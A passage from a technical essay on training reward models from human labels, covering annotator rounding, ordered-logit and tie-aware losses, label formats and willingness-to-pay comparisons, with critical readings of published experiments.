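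Suppose an annotator reports 70, the reward model predicts 68, and s is 10. The annotator gives exact scores 40% of the time and rounds to the nearest 10 the other 60%.

| Rounding unit | Interval | Probability of a 70 | Prior weight | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5 to 70.5 | 0.039 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 65 to 75 | 0.376 | 0.6 | 0.226 | 0.94 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.241, gives the posterior probabilities. Although the annotator gives exact scores fairly often, this 70 is almost certainly rounded, because rounding to the nearest 10 turns ten different whole-number scores into a 70. If the annotator rounded only 5% of the time, the probability that this 70 was rounded would be 0.34. A report of 73 would have to be exact because it is not a multiple of 10.

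The effect on training follows from a property of the normal distribution. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the prediction is:

(expected latent quality, given the report − r) / s²

Each training step is therefore a squared-error step, except that the target is the expected latent quality instead of the reported score. The reward model's current prediction affects that target. If the rounding unit is known, the targets are:

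| Report | Prediction | s | Rounding unit | Squared-error target | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 69.8 |
| 70 | 68 | 3 | 10 | 70 | 68.8 |
| 50 | 62 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 60.1 |

The correction barely changes the target in the first row, even though the score is rounded. It matters in the other two rows, where the rounding unit is large compared with the spread of judgements. In the last row, the annotator uses only 0, 50 and 100. Squared error would pull the prediction of 62 down by 12 points, but the corrected target is only 1.9 points below the prediction, because 62 is compatible with a 50 from this annotator.

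Single ratings are noisy, and if s is 10 points or more, modelling rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 would probably make little difference to the learned reward. Modelling rounding would be more useful for people who round to the nearest 25 or 50, and for scores at the ends of the scale.

Some ratings of 50 may reflect no judgement, such as those from a slider that nobody moved. Giustinelli and colleagues describe a model by Kleinjans and van Soest that separates genuine beliefs, rounding, and a tendency to answer 0, 50 or 100. A reward model could similarly include a regime in which a 50 has a fixed probability whatever the quality of the response. A 50 from that regime would not affect the predicted score.

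A large reward model may be able to put every prediction inside its interval. If s is also trained, the likelihood then improves as s shrinks towards zero, and the loss stops distinguishing between predictions in the same interval. Estimating s from repeated ratings, or checking it on data the model has not seen, would help prevent this.

### Limits of the data on each annotator

A developer also has to estimate how each annotator rounds, often from a small number of labels. Suppose an annotator rounds an unknown share of scores to the nearest 10 and reports the rest exactly. About a tenth of the exact scores will be multiples of 10 by chance. If the developer initially treats every share as equally likely and then sees five scores that are all multiples of 10, there is a 95% probability that the annotator rounds more than 56% of the time. After fifty such scores, that lower limit rises to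 94%.

The remaining uncertainty may not matter much. For the 70 with a prediction of 68, the posterior probability of rounding is 0.92 if the annotator rounds 56% of the time and 1 if they always round. It would be harder to interpret round scores from someone who seldom rounds, or to tell from five labels whether a 50 means "45 to 55" or "25 to 75".

One solution is to estimate all annotators together. Gardini and Mori faced a similar problem with smoking rates in small areas, and gave each area a random effect drawn from a common distribution. This pulls the estimates for areas with few observations towards the others. The random effect for each smoker in the cigarette-diary model does the same for rounding habits. An annotator's estimate would start at the group's typical behaviour and depend more on their own labels as these accumulate. A developer should still check whether coarse rounders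 got harder prompts, since the model could otherwise attribute an effect of the prompts to the annotators' rounding habits.

Allen, Griffith and colleagues warn in *Proximity and gravity* (2017) that heaped data alone generally do not allow a robust estimate of how people heap. A large spike at 70 with few scores on either side suggests that people rounded. But even with more labels, estimating how many of them started at 66 or 74 requires an assumption about what the distribution would have looked like without rounding. Generous annotators might round 66 up to 70 but leave 74 unchanged. A model that assumes rounding to the nearest 10 would then overestimate the quality of the responses they scored 70.

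Allen and colleagues could estimate the heaping process directly because their smokers both recalled their cigarettes and recorded them in a diary at the time. Annotators might provide similar paired data if they scored the same responses twice, once by typing a number and once on a slider without visible numbers. The slider would be a much weaker check than the diary, but it could show whether responses given a typed score of 70 span a wide or narrow range of slider positions.

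### Whether averages on a latent scale mean anything

Latent quality, unlike cigarette consumption, has no natural unit. Happiness surveys have a similar problem. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) conclude that answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average without strong additional assumptions. As they stressed in a 2015 presentation, this is true even if everyone uses the categories in the same way.

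The answers show what share of each group falls below each threshold, but not how far apart the thresholds are or how happiness is distributed between them. Stretching or compressing parts of the latent scale can reverse the order of the averages without changing any answer. According to Bond and Lang, standard models can rank the averages only if both groups have exactly the same variance. Otherwise, a lognormal transformation can reverse the result of an ordered probit model, which Liddell and Kruschke recommend for ratings.

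Responses F and G from the earlier five-point example show how this could affect a reward model. G had the higher average latent quality, 5 against 4.6, but annotators disagreed about it far more. Suppose that each step up the scale adds only half as much quality as the step before. Every annotator still ranks the responses in the same order and gives the same ratings, but F now has the higher average quality because G's worst judgements affect its average far more than its best ones.

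In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, including its relation to age, marriage, children and disability. None of them held without an assumption about the distribution of happiness.

One reply is that the assumptions need not be arbitrary. Bond and Lang themselves discuss restrictions that might allow comparisons. In the example, F overtakes G only if each step adds less than about 81% as much quality as the one before. Someone with good reason to think the steps are more equal than that can still rank G higher. A developer could test a ranking by repeating the analysis with several plausible spacings and checking when the order changes.

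Another option is to compare medians, since changing the spacing does not change which judgement is in the middle. G's median of 5 stays above F's 4.6 on any scale that preserves the order. But both medians lie above the last threshold at 4.5, so the ratings show only that more than half of the annotators gave each response a 5. Ranking the medians therefore still depends on the assumed normal distributions.

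For scores from 0 to 100, a developer can also define quality as the number an annotator would have given without rounding. The average then has a clear meaning, and a regime model has a definite quantity to estimate. However, a rise from 90 to 95 is still not necessarily as valuable as a rise from 50 to 55.

Direct comparisons avoid part of the difficulty. In the earlier calculation, about 58% of annotators preferred G to F, and changing the spacing doesn't affect that share. But the share alone doesn't determine how much better G is. The Bradley–Terry model converts the share into a reward gap by assuming a logistic function.

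## Training experiments with graded and tied labels

A graded comparison records how much better one response is than the other, but the Bradley–Terry loss discards that information. Several teams have trained models with losses that use it, and others have added ties. Most of them judged the results by how often a model ranked two responses correctly, although tuning also depends on the size of the reward gaps.

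### Four losses for graded comparisons

Suppose an annotator marks the better response as "slightly better" in one pair and "much better" in another. Let g be the reward gap, the better response's score minus the other's. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(g) for both pairs.

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta subtracted a fixed margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ(g − m)

Meta tried one set of margins with 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, a "slightly better" pair has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin. A "significantly better" pair has a loss of 2.13.

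Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

L = −m log σ(g)

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. The weights don't affect the best reward gap if all the labels for a pair are equally strong, but they can change which response gets the higher reward if the labels differ in strength. If seven annotators find B slightly better and three find A much better, minimising the plain loss puts B's reward above A's by log(7/3), or 0.85, while minimising the weighted loss puts A's above B's by log(9/7), or 0.25.

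A third approach turns each level into a soft label. Afsharrad and colleagues trace it to Apple's 2024 report on its language models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values for Meta's four levels. With these values, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10 for a "slightly better" pair and 2.94 for a pair at the top level.

Developers have to choose all of these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use an ordered logit, in which thresholds divide up the range of possible reward gaps and training learns where they lie. On a scale from −3 to +3, six thresholds separate seven levels:

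P("slightly better") = σ(ζ₂ − g) − σ(ζ₁ − g)

P("much better") = 1 − σ(ζ₃ − g)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded level. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring response 1 mirror those for preferring response 2, so training has to learn only three numbers.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the gap up when the gap is 1 and when it is 4. A negative number means the loss pushes the gap down. The margins and weights are 1 and 3, the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds are invented values of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

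| Loss | "Slightly better", gap 1 | "Slightly better", gap 4 | "Much better", gap 1 | "Much better", gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Fixed margin | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Ordered logit | 0 | −0.89 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A reward gap of 4 is too large for a slight preference, but only the soft label and the ordered logit reduce it. The margin and the weight make strong preferences count for more but do not penalize a gap for being too large.

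In the ordered logit, the probability of a preference of level k or stronger is σ(g − ζₖ). The margin loss contains the same expression when the margin equals the threshold. It therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better" and does not use the fact that the annotator could have chosen "better" but did not. In interval-censoring terms, it keeps only the lower bound. "Much better" has no upper bound, so the two losses are identical for that label, as the last two columns show.

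### Why the thresholds need a penalty

For example, a "slightly better" pair might have a score gap of 1, halfway between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. The ordered logit gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.24. If we multiply every score and threshold by 10, the gap becomes 10, the thresholds 5 and 15, and the probability rises to 0.99. The model still ranks every pair the same way and predicts the same levels. Its loss falls only because the logistic noise has a fixed width, which is now small compared with the distance between thresholds.

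Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training pair in the correct interval, stretching the scale always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the scale grows. No finite solution is optimal in that case. Pairs in the wrong interval limit this stretching, because their loss eventually grows in proportion to the scale. But a large reward model can fit most of its training pairs, and in the team's run without a penalty, the thresholds and scores both kept growing. Interval regression has the same problem when the estimated noise shrinks towards zero.

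To solve this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, which limits the thresholds and, through them, the rewards. The best λ was between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset, so a developer still has to choose λ by hand, and the choice affects the scale of the rewards. At λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and the team excluded versions of the model saved during those jumps.

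### The ordered logit against older losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit with the best of the three older losses in each case.

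| Dataset and base model | RewardBench, ordered logit | RewardBench, best older loss | RM-Bench, ordered logit | RM-Bench, best older loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | **0.843** | 0.802 (margin) | 0.651 | 0.657 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.779 | 0.800 (weight) | **0.647** | 0.630 (weight) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.807 (soft label) | **0.637** | 0.627 (soft label) |
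| HelpSteer3, Llama | **0.807** | 0.805 (soft label) | **0.676** | 0.673 (weight) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.749 | 0.756 (weight) | 0.601 | 0.620 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | **0.764** | 0.730 (weight) | **0.615** | 0.609 (margin) |

The symmetric ordered logit had the best average in 7 of the 12 settings. Its lead over the best older loss in each setting averaged only 0.2 percentage points, but this is a strict comparison because a developer would not know in advance which older loss would do best. Across all settings, the symmetric ordered logit averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the weight, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for the soft label.

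An advantage of about two points may not be reliable, because the team trained each model with a single random seed. The asymmetric ordered logit, which learns all six thresholds separately, averaged only 67.6%, 3.5 points below the symmetric version. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But three extra parameters in a model with billions should do little harm, and the asymmetric version could learn symmetric thresholds if they fit best. The gap suggests that chance or unstable training has a large effect on the scores.

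The team also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. It averaged 68.0% and came first in one setting. The published formula gives labels of 0 and +1 the same loss, which conflicts with the ordered logit formula. This is probably an indexing error, but if the code contains it too, the results understate what the method can do.

The main results leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so they don't show how much any of these methods gains from using preference strength. The ordered logit may also have learned from pairs that a standard comparison discards. One test used 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs, almost exactly the number in HelpSteer2-Preference before Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose average rating rounded to 0.

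### Shifting every label by one level

To imitate annotators who misjudge the strength of their preferences, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level at random. Doing this to every label changed the RewardBench average only from 0.843 to 0.846 and the RM-Bench average from 0.654 to 0.647. Replacing labels with random ones did much more damage. The RewardBench average fell to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, to 0.757 when half were, and to 0.532 when all were.

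The shift never reverses a preference, so it leaves the most important part of each label intact. A +1 becomes 0 or +2, and a −2 becomes −3 or −1. Upward and downward shifts also largely cancel over many pairs. The team calls this "systematic shift noise", but it is closer to random error. Annotators rating every preference one level too strong would be a different test, though learned thresholds could probably adapt to that if all annotators did it.

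Shifting 75% of the labels lowered the RewardBench average to 0.808, but shifting all of them brought it back up to 0.846. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so scores may vary by about four points between runs by chance. The ordered logit's largest lead over the best older loss in the main results was also about four points.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

An ordered logit can also predict which level an annotator chose, which is a better test of whether it has learned preference strength. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the symmetric version predicted the exact level for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

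To test whether the thresholds had to be learned during training, Afsharrad and colleagues trained models with the older losses, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. The best of these models predicted 16.1% of the levels exactly and came within one level for 48.7%.

Based on the overall shares of each label in HelpSteer2-Preference, always answering 0 would be right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordered logit does moderately better than this, while all three older methods do worse. Well-placed thresholds should do at least about as well as a constant guess, so the older models may have had poorly fitted thresholds rather than too little information about preference strength. These figures assume that the test kept the responses in their original order. If it always put the preferred response first, answering "slightly better"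 every time would be right for about 33% of pairs, more often than the ordered logit.

The model also did much better on its training pairs, predicting 60.2% of the levels exactly, so much of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs.

### Are the errors really smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues report that the ordered logit also makes smaller mistakes than a plain Bradley–Terry model. In their RewardBench comparison, using Llama and HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordered logit 282. On the wrongly ranked pairs, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.827 under Bradley–Terry and 0.501 under the ordered logit. They describe this 87% reduction in the average gap as better calibration, and expect it to make reinforcement learning safer.

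The second comparison uses raw reward differences, and the team reports no adjustment for scale. Dividing every score from the Bradley–Terry model by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds also limits the size of the ordered logit's rewards, while the plain loss does not. In the team's plots for HelpSteer3, models trained with the penalty gave evaluation responses average scores between about −2 and 2.

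The largest errors fell from about 20 to about 2.5, a factor of 8, and the average error fell by a similar factor of 7.6. We would expect this if the ordered logit had mainly changed the scale of the rewards. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly. The drop in the number of errors does not depend on the scale, but the 87% reduction in their average size is not good evidence of better calibration.

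A smaller reward scale would not protect a tuned language model either, because the solution to the tuning problem depends on the reward gap divided by β. Dividing both the rewards and β by 7.6 gives exactly the same model.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Wang and colleagues had already compared pointwise ratings with graded comparisons in October 2024, using the same prompts and responses for both. Their base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was much larger than the models in the later study. They trained one reward model to predict helpfulness ratings with squared error and others on the comparisons. They also trained models on the comparisons after first training them on the ratings. These are the overall RewardBench scores:

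| Loss | Trained from the base model | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Fixed margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on five-point ratings did about as well as those trained with the best loss for comparisons, even though more than a quarter of the pairs had equal ratings. A reward model can still use what it learns from other responses to tell equally rated ones apart. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from rating differences performed comparatively poorly.

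The weight improved on the plain loss by 1.2 points, and the margin did not improve on it. Much of the weight's advantage came from the Chat-Hard category, where models have to tell a great response from a good one. The score there rose from 80.3 to 83.5, while the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0. Somewhat surprisingly, giving slight preferences less weight helped with close comparisons.

Training on ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave a score of 93.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information in the two kinds of label. The combined model also received more training and more labels than a model trained on either kind alone, which may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues later raised the score to 94.1 by scaling up the change in the model's parameters between the two stages by a factor of 1.52.

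These scores are probably all a little too high. For each method, the team tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best score. It tuned the factor of 1.52 in the same way. Small differences in score between losses could come partly from this selection.

### Models that allow ties

Neither the plain Bradley–Terry loss nor the margin gives ties a probability, and developers often discard tied pairs. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from the 1960s and 1970s include them. Rao and Kupper assumed that people cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α. The probabilities are:

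P(first wins) = σ(g − α)

P(tie) = σ(α − g) − σ(−α − g)

This is a symmetric ordered logit with three levels. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g) + 2ν e^(−g/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−g/2) × P(first wins)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. In Davidson's model, ties do not affect the odds of one response winning over the other, which stay at e^g to 1. With α = log 3 and ν = 1, equally good responses tie half the time in both models, but the models differ for larger gaps:

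| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both models in DPO on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on pairs labelled by people. For each prompt, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as tied.

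Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. With either tie model, performance stayed about as high as with clear pairs alone, and the tuned model remained closer to the original.

The effect on the reward gaps was much larger. DPO defines an implicit reward from how much the tuned model raises or lowers a response's probability, so it produces gaps too. At β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues measured them on new Chinese–English translation pairs:

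| Training | Mean gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, tied pairs added | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, tied pairs added | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, tied pairs added | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A model trained only on clear pairs produced strong preferences, in either direction, between translations of nearly equal quality. The tie models' improvement was more than a change of scale, because the spread on tied pairs fell from 1.6 times the mean gap on clear pairs with ordinary DPO to less than half that gap with either tie model. These results are a reason for caution about Meta's practice of discarding close pairs, although the ties in this experiment came from automatic scores. However, a tie model would also teach the reward model to ignore any real preference that a coarse rating form had turned into a tie.

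### Forcing a choice between equal responses

Many rating forms do not allow ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out what happens if people perceive ties as Rao and Kupper described but have to pick a winner, and so choose at random. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices learns reward gaps that are too small. If equal responses would tie half the time, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38, a gap of 2 becomes 1.61 and a gap of 4 becomes 3.51. At that tie rate, no gap shrinks by more than log(5/3), or 0.51, and small gaps shrink most in proportion.

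Whether this matters depends on the tie model. If people instead follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 and still break ties by coin toss, the formulas imply that every gap shrinks by exactly half. This uniform change is harmless if the developer also halves β. Liu et al.'s result therefore shows a bias only if one accepts the Rao–Kupper scale as the true one.

The calculation also assumes that annotators pick at random between two responses they see as nearly equal. If they still lean towards the better one, forced choices lose less information than the calculation suggests.

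Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human labels with ties, so they asked the language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 to find ties in more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553. So few ties would have had little effect in training on the full dataset, so the team used smaller sets with varying shares of tied pairs. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was largest when every pair was tied. With only tied pairs, the tie model has no winners to learn from and mostly keeps the gaps small, so its advantage there probably reflects the harm that arbitrary preferences do to ordinary DPO.

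### Predicting a distribution of scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each whole-number score from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the better response gets the higher score:

P(better response wins) = Σ over s of p(better scores s) × P(other scores below s)

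Suppose the better response has a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 5, while the other is equally likely to score 6 or 4. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so the better response wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each response's final reward is the mean of its distribution, here 6.2 and 5.0. Rewards must stay between 1 and 9, so even unanimous labels can't make the gap between two rewards grow without limit.

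The training labels can be ordinary binary choices. On the same 32-billion-parameter base model, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Using the single most likely score as the reward, instead of the mean, lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because many pairs then tied. This drop comes from rounding in the model's output, not in the human labels, but it shows how much ranking information a scale of nine whole numbers can lose.

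Developers can add coarse quality labels to the binary choices. "Bad" responses should then score 1 to 3, "normal" ones 4 to 6 and "good" ones 7 to 9. In a test on role-playing conversations, with general preference data added to the training set, these were the overall scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 67.9 |
| Distribution of scores | 68.1 |
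| Distribution of scores with quality labels | 70.2 |

The quality labels helped here, where people had annotated the data in detail. They changed the overall score by −0.3 to +0.7 points on four general benchmarks, where the labels came mostly from an AI, with simple manual corrections. The role-play test also partly measures whether the highest-scoring response is "good" and the lowest-scoring one "bad", which favours a model trained on those categories.

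The same applies to the team's calibration test. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2% with the quality labels. The team calculated it for the categories "bad", "normal" and "good", which only the second model had learned to match to particular scores.

### What ranking benchmarks cannot show

RewardBench and RM-Bench check only the sign of each reward gap. A model that gives a "much better" pair a gap of 0.1 and a "slightly better" pair a gap of 5 gets both right. If a developer tunes a language model on these rewards with β = 0.5, the first gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.2, and the second multiplies them by about 22,000. A reward model's ranking score can therefore rise while its gaps become less accurate, or stay the same while they become more accurate.

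Predicting held-out graded labels tests the reward gaps more directly, as long as each model's thresholds are fitted to its own scale. A simpler check is the rank correlation between reward gaps and the recorded strength of preference, which does not depend on the reward's units. But both tests use the annotators' levels as the truth, so neither can reveal an error that those labels share.

Measuring the effect on a tuned language model is a more direct test, but few results are available. Wang and colleagues built DPO versions of the plain, margin and weighted losses. The tuned models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with uncertainty of about three points either way, so using preference strength made no measurable difference. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while a reward model scores new responses throughout tuning, so errors in the gaps between its scores have more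 opportunity to affect the tuned model.

A better experiment would tune the same language model on reward models that differ only in their loss, and have people compare the results. It would adjust β so that each tuned model drifts equally far from the original. Otherwise, a loss could appear better only because it produces larger or smaller rewards.

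## Label formats compared

A better loss makes better use of existing labels, but it can't supply information that annotators were never asked to provide. This matters most when some improvements are far more important than others. For example, correcting a dangerous medical error and tidying a clumsy sentence both improve a response, and a binary choice records each as one win.

### The number of levels

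Liu and colleagues tested their theory by training reward models on binary, three-level, five-level and continuous labels. A large reward model, rather than people, produced the labels. It scored both responses in each pair, and the team converted the difference in scores into a probability that the first response is better, which they used as the continuous label. For the other formats, they randomly picked one of the two nearest permitted labels, with odds set so that the average label equaled the probability.

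The team trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each kind of label. The table gives their average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
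| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Continuous | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The differences on held-out pairs are no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding a third level raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

Differences in label noise could explain this pattern. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, random rounding gives a binary label an average variance of 0.167, a three-level label 0.042 and a five-level label 0.012. Adding a third level therefore removes three quarters of the noise. But these gains depend on unbiased rounding, and the experiment did not test annotators who always tick the nearest label.

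In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss in this table measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from those of the large reward model.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
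| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning. Ties have a small, inconsistent effect on RewardBench accuracy but a large effect on the loss. Without ties, both models ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly, yet their loss was higher than the 0.69 they would get by scoring every pair equally. At least some of their reward gaps must therefore have been far too large. Chen and colleagues found that ties also limited the gaps in their translation experiments.

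### Putting a percentage on "slightly better"

Liu and colleagues use four different percentages to define "slightly better": 75% in their proposed guideline, 80% in their experiment, 70% as an example in their conclusion, and 60% in the lay summary of the conference version.

The percentage assigned to "slightly better" has a large effect on the reward. A label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and a label of 80% to a gap of 1.39. If two responses start out equally common and β is 0.5, tuning makes the slightly better one 2.3 times as common with the 60% label and 16 times as common with the 80% label. A developer could check the percentage by asking a larger group to compare a sample of the pairs that annotators marked "slightly better".

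A clear definition of a label also cannot make an unstable judgement stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left "slightly better" pairs out of its model tests because participants too rarely repeated their choices on those pairs.

Even an accurate percentage measures how much people agree on which response is better, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both pairs would get a label close to 100%.

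### Why comparisons can select the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best available language model if its only data are comparisons that don't record how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, model 2 writes the better poem, and they behave identically on every other prompt. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers model 1 overall, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparison labels are identical. Any training method that uses only these labels must select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons does not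 help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success but gives no estimate of how often comparisons fail in practice. Comparisons are enough if one model is better on every prompt. But Whitfill and Slocum found that training involves trade-offs. Of the 100 validation pairs they followed through a DPO run, 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell.

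A graded comparison solves part of the problem, but its top grade, "much better", covers both large and enormous improvements. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, fixing a medical error is worth 100 units and each of two style improvements is worth 0.2. On a scale from 1 to 3, an annotator might give the medical fix a 3 and each style improvement a 1, so the medical fix correctly outweighs the two style improvements. But four style improvements would outweigh the medical fix, when it should take more than 500.

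### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking what they would pay for it. Whitfill and Slocum applied this method, called willingness to pay, to pairs of responses. The annotator picks the better response and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

Training then fits the reward gap to the payment w:

L = (r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) − w)²

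Whitfill and Slocum prove that training a reward model this way leads to the best available language model if the payments are accurate for every pair. The proof assumes that money has a constant value, so an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1. Ordinary ratings don't work this way, since a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

Five annotators provided more than 25,000 of these judgements, which Whitfill and Slocum published as a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The annotators said that entering a payment lengthened each comparison by about 6% to 10%. In one pair with a high rescaled value of 6.34, one response listed common data structures and the other contained only the error message "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family".

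### How reliable the payments are

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. They also divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation, which removes the effect of overstating every payment by the same factor. This does not correct for an annotator who exaggerates only when safety is involved, and it can distort the values if one annotator happened to receive more important prompts than another.

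Some annotators entered amounts of money, while others gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset mixes the two. Only one annotator labelled each training pair. Several people labelled a small separate set, and they agreed about 67% of the time.

Annotators may also favour round sums. The published distribution of payments is smooth, but it shows rescaled values, and rescaling could hide clusters at round amounts. If one annotator's payments have a standard deviation of $2 and another's have a standard deviation of $4, dividing by the standard deviation moves a spike at $5 to 2.5 for the first and 1.25 for the second. A count of each annotator's original amounts would show whether they rounded.

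Rounding would probably do less harm here than on a short scale. If an annotator rounds $103 to $100 and 18 cents to 20 cents, the first improvement is still worth about 500 times as much as the second. The squared loss is a bigger danger because it gives extreme payments a lot of influence, including typos such as $500 for $5.

To test the labels, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments, using a version of DPO with a squared loss, and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the first model's reward gaps had a 55.92% lower squared error against the payments than the second model's. They take this as evidence that payments contain information the Bradley–Terry model does not recover from choices.

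The comparison favours the model trained to minimise this error, as well as any model with smaller gaps. Suppose ordinary DPO produced gaps that varied as much as the payments but were unrelated to them, and the responses in each pair were in random order. Predicting a gap of zero for every pair would then halve the squared error without using any information about the responses. This is a realistic concern, since ordinary DPO favoured the preferred response in only 51.1% of held-out pairs.

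A correlation would be a fairer test. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes correlating the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the result.

### Tuning on payments

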